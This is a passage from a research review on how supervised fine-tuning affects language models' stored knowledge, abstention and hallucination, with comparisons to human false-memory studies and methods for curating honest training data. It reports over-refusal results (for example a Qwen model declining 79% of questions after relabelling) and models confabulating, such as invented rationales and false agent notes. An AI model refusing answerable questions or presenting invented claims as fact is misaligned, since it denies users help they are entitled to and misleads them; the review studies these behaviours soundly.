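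Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, tested whether a model's internal signal that a question is unanswerable survives fine-tuning. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, made it much worse at declining unanswerable questions. A simple classifier could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activity. A classifier trained on the model before this fine-tuning also worked afterwards, so the signal had kept much the same form. The model regained much of its lost ability to decline unanswerable questions after only 60 training updates on data that included "I don't know" answers.

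They also repaired the model by resetting a fifth of its weights to their earlier values and then adjusting them. The average F1 score on five tests, which reflects both missed and needless refusals, rose from 52% to 73%. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed. Resetting randomly chosen neurons and making the same adjustment raised the score to 65%. Much of the recovery therefore did not depend on finding the right neurons.

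The classifier result is less informative about ordinary questions, such as where a minor botanist was born, because the unanswerable questions came from FalseQA and rest on false premises. A classifier could pick them out because they are odd, whatever the model knows.

Shen and colleagues' evidence points the other way. They plotted activity in Llama's final layer and found that known facts and unfamiliar invented facts formed separate groups before fine-tuning. After the model had learned a different set of invented facts, the groups were indistinguishable. However, a classifier can find a distinction that a plot of the main directions of variation misses. Their own analysis also gives a reason not to read too much into the plot:

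$$|A(\theta) - A(\theta_0)| \le L\,\|W\|\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|h_\theta(q) - h_{\theta_0}(q)\|\big]$$

Here $A$ is the model's average tendency to abstain on questions $q$ that it should decline, and $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are its weights before and after fine-tuning. The vector $h$ is the final-layer activity, $W$ turns that activity into scores for the next token, and $L$ limits how quickly abstention can change with those scores. The inequality means that a large fall in abstention requires a large shift in final-layer activity. This shift would occur whether the model had lost the signal or had only stopped using it.

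General-purpose SFT appears to preserve a related signal, the direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with later versions, including some that had been through SFT alone, and found that this direction was very similar before and after. The direction for refusing harmful requests did change, but that kind of refusal has little to do with ignorance.

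On balance, the evidence suggests that a fine-tuned model keeps its internal signal of whether it knows an answer, but that the signal has less influence on what the model says. Developers may be able to use this signal when they choose training data. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) builds its abstention examples from a model's internal beliefs, aiming to avoid both needless refusals and hallucinations.

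### Whether lost facts are still stored

A model that no longer names Bellini may have lost the fact or may be unable to retrieve it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues proposed a way to measure knowledge that does not depend on the model's chosen answer. For each question, they paired every correct answer with every plausible wrong one and counted how often a scoring method $S$ ranked the correct one higher:

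$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs, $a$ is a correct answer and $\tilde a$ a wrong one. If a method that uses the model's internal activity scores higher than every method that uses only its output probabilities, the model has hidden knowledge.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in three of them, for a score of 0.375. A classifier that used the model's internal activity did so in all eight.

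Across three models, the internal measure of knowledge was on average 40% higher than the best external one, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Some of this knowledge was of little practical use. Choosing the answer the classifier scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples.

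*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests whether a model has stored a fact by looking only at its outputs, so the method also works on models whose weights are not public. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Two of those questions reversed the direction of the fact. For example, a model might say where Oasis played its first concert but fail to name the famous band that played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

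GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the leading models, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Recall was worse for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% from the most-visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the obscure ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

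Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model retrieve what it has stored, although stored facts may also be easier to work out from related ones.

Both studies show that a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. But they tested finished models without comparing them with their base versions, so they don't show that fine-tuning made the facts hard to retrieve. The experiments that brought back suppressed facts, through brief retraining or by removing one direction of change from the weights, are more direct evidence of that. Kaplan and colleagues accept that some of the losses they measured may be failures of recall.

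Research by Ghosal and colleagues, which *PRISM* (2026) summarises, suggests that fine-tuning a model on facts it has stored poorly can make it rely less on cues about the particular subject. It then gives generic but plausible answers even when it encodes the right one. On an accuracy test, this would look like knowledge loss, although the cause is closer to a habit of guessing.

### An experiment to measure both outcomes

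Both explanations can hold in the same model. Interference better explains most knowledge loss, because the loss depends on how many new facts the model stores and how closely their subjects resemble those of old facts. A learned habit of guessing better explains why models answer beyond their knowledge, because training on unknown claims nearly eliminated refusals on biographies even though the number of refusal examples stayed the same. But interference may also overwrite a model's habit of abstaining, and guessing may hide facts that the model still stores.

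None of these experiments measured both outcomes while separating the effect of storing new facts from the effect of practising answers to unknown questions. A single experiment could do this by varying the two independently. Researchers would first question a base model repeatedly to find which facts it knows, then set aside some known and some unknown facts for testing. Every training run would include the same known questions with their answers and the same unknown questions with refusals. The runs would differ in how they presented a further set of unknown facts.

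| Further unknown facts | Weights trained | Stores new facts | Practises answering beyond knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | No | No |
| Stated in ordinary documents | All | Yes | No |
| Given as questions and answers | Attention only | Hardly any | Yes |
| Given as questions and answers | All | Yes | Yes |

Training only the attention weights is useful here because Kaplan and colleagues' small model, when trained that way, learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts. The experiment would also need an attention-only run with extra known material in place of the further facts, so that the amount of training stays equal. This run would show whether freezing weights itself changes how often a model declines to answer.

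If interference only erases known facts and the habit of guessing only reduces abstention, the model trained on documents should lose known facts but still decline questions it never could answer. The attention-only model should keep its known facts but decline less often. If training on documents also made the model decline less often, that would suggest that interference can overwrite the tendency to say "I don't know". If the attention-only model lost accuracy on known facts, the habit of guessing must have spread to familiar questions.

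The scoring could follow *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), which divides questions by whether the original model answered them correctly, then measures accuracy on one group and abstention on the other. Researchers should ask each question twice, once with "I don't know" allowed and once with an answer required, as Koriat and Goldsmith did with their students. If the model gives the correct answer only when an answer is required, it still has the knowledge and was withholding the answer.

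The comparison should also use prompts with varied wording, because a single prompt format could distort the results. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option makes models decline problems they can solve. If a model gets a known fact wrong even when it must answer, the passage test from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* would help show whether the fact is hard to recall or no longer stored.

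## Which human mechanisms have a counterpart in language models

Language models reproduce some of the mechanisms behind false memories in people, but most of the evidence comes from tests in which the model can still read the text it is asked about. Typically, researchers give a model a list at the start of a conversation and then ask questions about it. The list stays available, and the model's weights don't change. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the model can no longer read the training text when it answers questions.

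The two kinds of memory are not equivalent. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to treat any false statement in a marked part of its prompt like a fact from pre-training. On some tests it did almost as well as models fine-tuned on each false fact separately, but on others it fell short.

| Mechanism in people | Verdict for models | Source of the evidence |
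|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar memories | Carries over | Weights and conversation |
| Lowering the criterion for answering | Carries over in part | Weights |
| Misjudging where an item came from | Carries over in part | Mostly conversation |
| Treating one's own inventions as fact | Carries over in part | Stored notes |
| Filling gaps from embarrassment | Untested | – |
| Failing to filter out irrelevant memories | Untested | Loosely related tasks |

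### Confusing similar memories

If this mechanism carries over to language models, storing new facts should damage old ones more when the two are similar. Kaplan and colleagues found this in a model's weights when they taught it about invented places. Self-distillation prevented most of the damage and kept the model's representations of real places from drifting further than they did when it learned random identifiers.

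The fine-tuned model's error matches the human finding of interference rather than source confusion. The model gave the wrong country for a city, whereas Henkel and Franklin's volunteers misjudged whether they had seen an object or imagined it.

Similar facts also interfere within a conversation. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave the older model GPT-J lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by either meaningless filler or ten more facts. The extra facts lowered recall more than filler of about the same length. Recall fell most when the extra facts were about the same people, even though they didn't contradict anything on the list.

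In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) had GPT-4.1 study a list of object-location pairs, then asked whether particular pairs had been on it. When each object and location belonged to one pair, the model wrongly accepted 16.9% of new combinations. When each belonged to 20 pairs, it accepted 52.5%. It still recognised at least 97% of the real pairs in both cases, so it had not lost them. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the old answer was lost.

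The standard laboratory test of false memory has given conflicting results in language models. Human volunteers study words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", then say whether "sleep", a related word known as the lure, was on the list. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave the test to six open models in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, which cites a study in which people accepted 70% of the lures. Cao and colleagues gave a similar test to GPT-4.1.

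Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, used models with two kinds of memory: attention, which can look up individual earlier words, and a recurrent state, which is a fixed-size summary. They tested each model intact and again with only the summary of the list.

| Study | Model | Lures accepted | Unrelated new words accepted |
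|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| | Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Afendulev and colleagues | Qwen3.5 4B, intact | 0% | 0% |
| | Qwen3.5 4B, summary only | 87% | 10% |

Cao and colleagues concluded that models are susceptible to false memories as people are, though the two small open models they also tested rejected every lure. de Langis and colleagues concluded that larger models are not susceptible. The experiment on hybrid models helps explain why the effect is so weak in both studies. Unlike people, models can look back at the list. All six hybrid models rejected every lure when intact, but accepted between 29% and 99% of lures when they had only the summary.

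Removing half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurred in training, which could itself cause errors. Keeping only the attention memory also led three of the six models to falsely accept 29% to 60% of lures, partly because they accepted unrelated words too. Still, human-like false memory seems to depend on having the gist of a list without its exact words. Weights also store facts in compressed form, so fine-tuning may be a better place to look for the effect than conversation. None of the three studies trained a model on the lists.

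### Lowering the criterion for answering

In Koriat and Goldsmith's account, people answer when their confidence passes a threshold. A counterpart in language models would require an internal signal of whether the model knows the answer, and training that shifts the threshold without weakening the signal. The evidence for both is fairly good. The signal mostly seems to survive fine-tuning, and training on claims the model didn't know nearly eliminated refusals on biographies.

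A fall in refusals could also mean that the signal has become weaker. Signal detection theory, which Cao and colleagues used to score their memory tests, can separate the two:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

For abstention, let $H$ be the share of known questions the model answers and $F$ the share of unknown questions it answers. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, and $d'$ measures how well the model distinguishes known from unknown questions.

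Suppose a model answers 90% of known questions and 20% of unknown ones, which gives a $d'$ of 2.1. If fine-tuning raises these to 98% and 50%, $d'$ is still about 2.1, so only the criterion has fallen. If they become 90% and 50% instead, $d'$ drops to 1.3, and the model has become worse at distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't. Applying this test to Becker and colleagues' models would require sorting the biographies' subjects by what the base model knew about them.

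Supervised fine-tuning gives a model thousands of examples of answering and changes the weights that determine when it answers, so the effect persists after training ends. This cause has no demonstrated counterpart in people, since forced answering made Koriat and Goldsmith's students slightly more cautious, if anything.

### Misjudging where an item came from

People infer the source of a memory from its contents, and they make mistakes when those contents are misleading. A model could make a similar error only if some trace usually distinguished its own words from words it has read.

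*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a word-pair test used with people. Six open models, from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, either copied the second word of a pair or made one up. They then judged whether each second word was their own or supplied. When asked straight away, all six recognised their own words every time. Their errors on supplied words came mainly from failing to copy the word correctly.

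In a second experiment, the models completed 10 or 20 pairs before answering questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 38% of the words they had generated and 76% of the words they had been given. People tend to err in the same direction, mistaking imagined words for perceived ones.

The similarity may be mostly superficial. These figures mean that the models called 38% of their own words and 24% of the supplied words their own. Most of them could hardly tell the two apart and tended to answer "supplied". One version of Gemma 3 27B was wrong about all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception and distinguished the sources well.

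Ranjan and colleagues interpret the advantage for supplied words as support for the source monitoring framework, in which perceived items leave more sensory detail. But both kinds of word reach a model as text, and a general preference for one answer could produce the advantage without inference from remembered qualities. The researchers also left the software's limit on conversation length at its default setting. If some conversations exceeded that limit, the models could no longer read the earliest pairs.

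Telling the models whether each judgement was right brought accuracy to about 57% for both kinds of word, but it also made Gemma 3 12B begin to reverse its answers. In the shorter test, Llama 3.3 70B became better at judging sources, but its stated confidence became worse than chance at predicting whether it was right.

Other experiments show that models respond differently to text they wrote themselves. G. and Lindsey (2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*) measured how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's predictions were more certain on its own earlier answers than on other models' answers to the same questions. The base version showed no such difference. In OLMo 3 32B, the effect first appeared after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and only in text marked as the assistant's turn. Part of the effect came from an internal measure of how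 surprising each token was, so the model's own text stands out partly because it is easy to predict.

A trace like this can mislead a model about its own intentions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an unrelated word into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When the researchers had artificially activated the word's concept while the model was reading the earlier text, it more often claimed the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. Activating the concept after the reply did not have this effect. Of these results, this is the closest to a human source error, because the model relied on evidence that would normally have been good.

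A trace can also fail to affect a model's answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) activated concepts inside a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Its internal activity showed that it had detected them, but it usually answered that it had not. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9% of the activated concepts, up from 0.3%, and false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

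There is much less evidence about facts learned in training. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models learned false claims from synthetic documents about equally well regardless of how credible the people and institutions making the claims appeared. The experiment did not test whether the models could later name the source of a claim. Models may also confuse what they learned in training with what is in the prompt. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) warns that when a document in the prompt overlaps with the training data, an answer can look as if it came from the document when the model produced it from what it learned in training.

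### Treating one's own inventions as fact

Witnesses who had to invent details sometimes remembered them as real a week later. The nearest test in language models involves agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step. In the Reflexion method, an agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, performing household tasks in a text simulation. The agent wrote notes on 50 tasks. For 16 of these, at least half of the notes after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes on those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation had restated the correct task before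 every attempt.

When the researchers erased the notes, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt. With the notes, those two had taken seven and eight attempts. The agent still failed the other 14 within ten attempts, so in most cases the false notes were not the only obstacle. Replacing the agent's own diagnosis with a list of failed actions raised the share of notes naming the right object to 86%, but the agent solved only three tasks. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object in every note but solved only two tasks.

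Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation and compare it to a failure of reality monitoring. False notes persisted and guided later attempts, as invented memories can in people. But the agent may have trusted its notes without mistaking them for observations. The measure is also imprecise, because a note can leave out the mug without being false. The notes are text the agent rereads, so the study does not show whether training on an invention would have the same effect.

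### Filling gaps from embarrassment

The evidence that patients confabulate to avoid embarrassment is weak. To show a counterpart in language models, researchers would have to hold the reward for answering constant and show that a model invents more when admitting ignorance would look bad.

Models might have learned from human writing that experts rarely admit ignorance, but most tests already give them a simpler reason to guess. Researchers could test this by asking the same unanswerable questions under prompts that make "I don't know" seem more or less shameful. None of the experiments described here did so. A difference in the answers would show that the model had learned how people behave when embarrassed, though not that it was embarrassed itself.

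### Failing to filter out irrelevant memories

Schnider's patients recognised pictures but could not tell which ones belonged to the current run of the test. A model with the same fault would use outdated information as though it still applied.

de Langis and colleagues gave their models a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. The models sorted only 27% to 44% of the cards correctly, compared with 70% to 80% for people, and between 31% and 50% of their responses followed the previous rule. But they did no better the longer a rule had been in force, so they may never have learned the rules from feedback at all. They also did badly when they had to respond to the middle letter of a string and ignore its neighbours, perhaps because they had trouble finding the middle.

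One of Dixit and colleagues' agents spent its first three attempts following a search plan that suited an earlier room layout. This looks more like the behavior of Schnider's patients, but it is a single case.

Cao and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. As their test of objects and locations went on, GPT-4.1's false acceptance rate rose from 12.7% to 64.9%, while it continued to recognise nearly all the pairs it had studied. By then the objects and locations had also appeared in many test questions, so the model may have confused what it had seen during the test with what it had studied. But the conversation had also become much longer, which could explain the errors just as well.

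Schnider's test would be easy to adapt by showing a model the same words in two runs and asking it which words were repeated within the second run. To adapt it to fine-tuning, one could train a model on two sets of facts, one after the other, and ask it which set each fact came from.

### Supplied answers and invented ones

The comparison between SFT and forced fabrication has a basic flaw because the training answers come from someone other than the model and are usually true. The model writes nothing during ordinary SFT, so even if it would have placed Benedict in Louisiana, that guess never enters the text it learns from.

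| Situation | Who produces the answer | Is it true? | What the learner practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced fabrication | The witness | No | Inventing details |
| Wrong guess, then correction | The learner, then the teacher | Yes, after correction | Replacing a guess |
| Forced test of general knowledge | The student | Sometimes | Reporting the best available answer |
| Ordinary SFT | A person or another model | Usually | Giving specifics whenever asked |
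| Training on unchecked outputs | The model itself | Sometimes | Repeating its own guesses |

Psychologists make the same distinction. *The Impact of Emotion and Sex on Fabrication and False Memory Formation* separates misinformation that people generate themselves, as in forced fabrication, from misinformation they receive from others. A false answer written by a crowd worker is the second kind. The distinction may matter less for memory than it seems to, judging by the title of *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*.

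Ordinary SFT is closer to training the model to always give an answer, as students must on a test that doesn't let them skip questions. The parallel is not exact, because students give the best answer they have, while the model learns to give someone else's.

Training a model on its own unchecked outputs is the closer parallel to forced fabrication. Suppose developers ask the base model where Benedict is and then train it on its answer, "Louisiana". The model already gave Louisiana some probability, so training has less to change than it would for "Hubbard County". Training turns one of several guesses into a settled answer, much as an interviewer did by telling witnesses that their made-up answers were right. It should also interfere less with other facts, because the model has less new to store.

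*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes close to testing this. Researchers fine-tuned three models on biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions, using either human-written text or the models' own answers. They split the answers into individual claims. In one run they trained on a random selection of claims, and in another on claims that a reference text supported. The table shows the percentage of supported claims when the models then wrote about people who were not in the training data.

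| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 25.5 | 31.6 |
| Human-written | 54.9 | 36.2 | 32.9 |
| Model's own, random claims | 53.4 | 43.3 | 42.2 |
| Model's own, supported claims | 69.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 |

Training on random claims gave worse results than training on supported ones in all three subjects, by 7 to 20 points, as one would expect if practice at inventing encourages more invention. But random claims gave better results than human-written text in six of the nine comparisons, even though many of the random claims were false. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar true claims do more harm than a model's own false ones.

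Training on random claims also gave better results than no further training in every case, but that does not show that training on invented claims is harmless. The fine-tuned models wrote much shorter answers, which tend to contain fewer errors. The checking also influenced the random sets, because the researchers matched the number of claims about each subject to the checked sets. The models therefore presumably learned to say less about subjects on which they had little reliable knowledge.

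All of these tests asked models about new topics, whereas the interview studies asked witnesses about the details they had invented. For a direct comparison, researchers would take questions a base model cannot answer and train one copy on its own wrong guesses and another on equally plausible wrong answers from a different model. They would then ask both copies the same questions again, with "I don't know" allowed. If inventing an answer has an effect of its own, the first copy should repeat its false answers more often than the second, even after adjusting for the higher probability it gave them before training.

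## Choosing fine-tuning data for honesty

When a training answer contains a fact the base model lacks, a developer can replace the answer with "I don't know", leave the example out, rewrite the answer without the fact, or teach the model the fact first. Each method has reduced errors in at least one experiment. The methods differ in how many correct answers the developer gives up and in whether they address the model's loss of existing knowledge, its tendency to answer beyond its knowledge, or both.

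### Replacing unknown answers with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the training set in which half the facts were unknown to PaLM 2-S, changing the answers for the unknown half to "I don't know", and fine-tuned the model again. At early stopping, this model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right.

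To compare the two, both figures have to be shares of all test questions. The relabelled model answers 0.587 × 0.618, or about 36.3%, of all test questions correctly and 22.4% wrongly. The table gives these shares for both stages of training, in percent.

| Training answers | Stage | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Unknown ones relabelled | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
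| Original | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| Unknown ones relabelled | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Relabelling removed about five times as many wrong answers as correct ones. If each wrong answer loses a point, relabelling raises the model's score at early stopping from −14 to +14. Most tests count only correct answers, so on them relabelling would appear to make the model worse.

Relabelling also seems to have limited knowledge loss. The model trained on relabelled data stayed at 61.8% accuracy on the questions it answered between early stopping and 50 epochs, probably because it had to learn only one phrase for unfamiliar questions instead of thousands of new facts.

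*R-Tuning* (2023) had tried the idea earlier on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. One version replaced the answers to uncertain questions with refusals, and models trained this way refused unanswerable questions at a very high rate. The main version kept the correct answers in the training text and added expressions of uncertainty. This preserves more of the data, but it should do less to prevent interference because the model still has to learn the unknown facts.

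Relabelling has much larger drawbacks for some newer models than for others. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the questions that the model never got right. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this more than halved the wrong answers compared with ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct became far more cautious, declining 79% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 78.7% with ordinary SFT to 11.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 21.3% to 9.8%. It had answered 22.7% correctly before this training, so it now gave fewer than half of the correct answers it was capable of.

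A milder version used the model's own reasoning as the training text. For questions the model never got right, the text was an attempt that ended in "I don't know", and for the rest it was an attempt that reached the correct answer. After training, Qwen got 23.8% right, and its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 48.4%. Llama's wrong answers rose slightly, from 53.1% to 56.8%. Relabelling can therefore make a model say "I don't know" too often or too rarely even when the rule for choosing the questions is the same, so a developer has to measure both kinds of error afterwards.

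### Leaving out unknown facts

Deleting the unknown examples made almost no difference to PaLM at early stopping and prevented most of the later damage. Gekhman and colleagues found that going further and keeping only the facts the model knows best did not give the best results. With training sets of equal size, a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts scored 40.5% at early stopping, while one trained only on MaybeKnown facts, which the base model gets right on some attempts, scored 43.6%.

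Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown test facts. Accuracy on these was 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown facts and 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts, while accuracy on HighlyKnown test facts was nearly the same (98.4% and 98.7%). The model learns little beyond the format from examples it always gets right. If it can produce either Punta Gorda or Belmopan as the capital of Toledo District, training on that example makes it prefer Punta Gorda, and this preference for the better-supported answer may carry over to other half-remembered facts.

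A natural mixture of facts did almost as well with early stopping, but its accuracy fell more with long training. The MaybeKnown set still gave 43.2% accuracy after 50 epochs. So a developer doesn't have to use only MaybeKnown facts, as long as the filter keeps them in.

Li and colleagues tried to get more out of such data by sorting the facts again after training. About 31% of the facts that had been WeaklyKnown to Qwen2-7B had moved to a higher category, although the model had trained only on MaybeKnown ones. The researchers then trained it on the facts that were now MaybeKnown and replayed some of the HighlyKnown ones. This required sorting the whole dataset a second time but raised accuracy only from 33.0% to 33.8%, and further rounds brought no improvement.

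Most of the computation in filtering goes into sorting examples by whether the model knows the answer. At 170 model runs per example, sorting a set the size of those in the PaLM experiment takes about a million runs. Gekhman and colleagues examined two methods that need less computation. One used fewer than ten sets of solved examples, and the other asked the model how likely the reference answer was to be true. With both, fine-tuned models later got more of the supposedly unknown questions right, so the labels were less accurate.

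Filtering also removes the unfamiliar questions from which the model could have learned to decline. Kang and colleagues showed that a model learns how to respond to such questions from the target answers paired with them. A filtered set should therefore protect known facts without teaching the model when to say "I don't know".

### Rewriting longer answers

A paragraph may contain a dozen facts the model knows and one it doesn't, so dropping the whole example also discards the known facts. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LIMA, a small and carefully written fine-tuning set, in which an answer cites a 2009 paper to support a statement about the migration of glial cells in the brain. Few models will have learned that reference, but training on the answer can still teach any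 of them that a good answer includes a reference.

Researchers have proposed several ways to edit such answers:

| Method | Starting text | Claims it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model's own answer | All of them |
| UNIT-cut | The original answer | Those the model is most certain of |
| Evidence Rewrite | The base model's own answer | Those that Wikipedia supports |
| Recall Rewrite | The original answer | Those the base model can recall |

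*FLAME* describes the simplest method. A model classifies each instruction by whether it calls for facts. Instructions that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon, keep their human answers in the training data. For those that do, the base model writes the training answer, using five similar instructions with human answers as examples.

A pilot experiment with Llama 2 7B motivated the work. The base model wrote biographies with and without access to retrieved documents. With the documents, 55.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 39.1% without them. But the model fine-tuned on the more accurate biographies was 35.7% accurate, compared with 37.9% for the model fine-tuned on the less accurate ones. Presumably, the retrieved documents had added facts to the training biographies that the model hadn't learned.

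UNIT-cut removes the parts of an answer that the base model is uncertain about. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o split each answer into claims, estimated the base model's uncertainty about each claim from its token probabilities, dropped the most uncertain quarter, and had GPT-4o join the rest into a new answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the original and edited versions of a set of long human-written answers full of niche detail. Adding more of the original answers made the model less truthful about new subjects after only three epochs, while adding more of the edited answers made it more truthful. But a model judge told to disregard truthfulness rated the answers less helpful after the edit.

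To avoid that loss, they also tried leaving the answers intact and adding a list of the uncertain claims at the end, a method they call UNIT. Helpfulness and truthfulness did not change significantly. But the lists were little help in finding errors. The models sorted claims correctly 50% to 55% of the time, averaged over true and false claims, where chance is 50%. Even with the best possible threshold, this measure of uncertainty would have reached only about 62%.

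Becker and colleagues introduced the other two methods. In Evidence Rewrite, the base model writes an answer and then a longer version of it. GPT-4o mini splits the longer version into claims, checks each against Wikipedia passages, and writes a new answer from the supported ones. Recall Rewrite starts from the original answer and, without outside evidence, removes the claims that fail the recall test the researchers used to sort Open Assistant.

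This example uses a biography of an invented botanist: "Clara Westerholm was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1841. She studied mosses and described 212 species. Her letters are a delight to read." A helper model splits the biography into six claims and prompts the base model with five questions about each claim that depends on knowledge. The counts below are also invented.

| Claim | Questions with a supporting answer | Questions with a contradicting answer | Decision |
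|---|---|---|---|
| She was a Swedish botanist | 5 | 0 | Keep |
| She was born in Uppsala | 1 | 4 | Remove |
| She was born in 1841 | 3 | 2 | Keep |
| She studied mosses | 2 | 0 | Keep |
| She described 212 species | 0 | 0 | Remove |
| Her letters are a delight to read | – | – | Keep (opinion) |

The year passes even though the model's answers to two questions contradict it. The test allows up to two such questions because a badly worded question can produce a wrong answer even when the model knows the fact. Uppsala fails because the model usually names another town. A claim also needs supporting answers to at least two questions, so the number of species fails because the model never gives it, even though it never gives a different number either.

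The helper then makes the smallest edit that removes the two failed claims: "Clara Westerholm was a Swedish botanist, born in 1841. She studied mosses. Her letters are a delight to read." If the opinion about her letters had been all that remained, the helper would have replaced the whole answer with a fixed statement that it didn't have enough information.

The method removes true claims as readily as false ones. One training answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3-4B-Base generated 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method removed the 85% figure.

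### What the rewriting methods achieved

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on each version of the Open Assistant data and asked each resulting model for the same 500 biographies. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from their published figures.

| Training answers | Claims supported | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
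| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 45.1% | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also half of the supported ones. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. A developer who wants the most reliable answers would choose Recall Rewrite, while one who wants to keep the most correct information would choose UNIT-cut. Recall Rewrite was also more reliable on WildHalu, where the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, compared with 81.2% for UNIT-cut.

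The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 252 people, and most of these refusals were well placed. The model trained on the original answers had written biographies of 248 of them, and in 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It had described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who competed in the Eurovision Song Contest.

Refusals explain only part of the improvement. For the 248 people whom both models described, Recall Rewrite cut the average number of false claims from 15.6 to 8.0 and the average number of true ones from 14.7 to 10.3, so the model had also learned to give less detail.

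The size of the effect depends heavily on how many refusals the training data contain. The main Recall Rewrite set had 302. In another run with 100, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and support was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT-cut. Refusals alone are not enough, since they had no effect when the surrounding answers contained claims unknown to the model. But much of Recall Rewrite's lead over UNIT-cut probably comes from combining refusals with answers that leave out such claims.

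The refusals look less favourable on a test called UnknownBench. Half of its questions are answerable, and the other half have no answer because they rest on a false premise or an invented word. Precision is the share of refusals that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses. The arrows run from the original answers to Recall Rewrite, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

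| Part of the test | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions refused |
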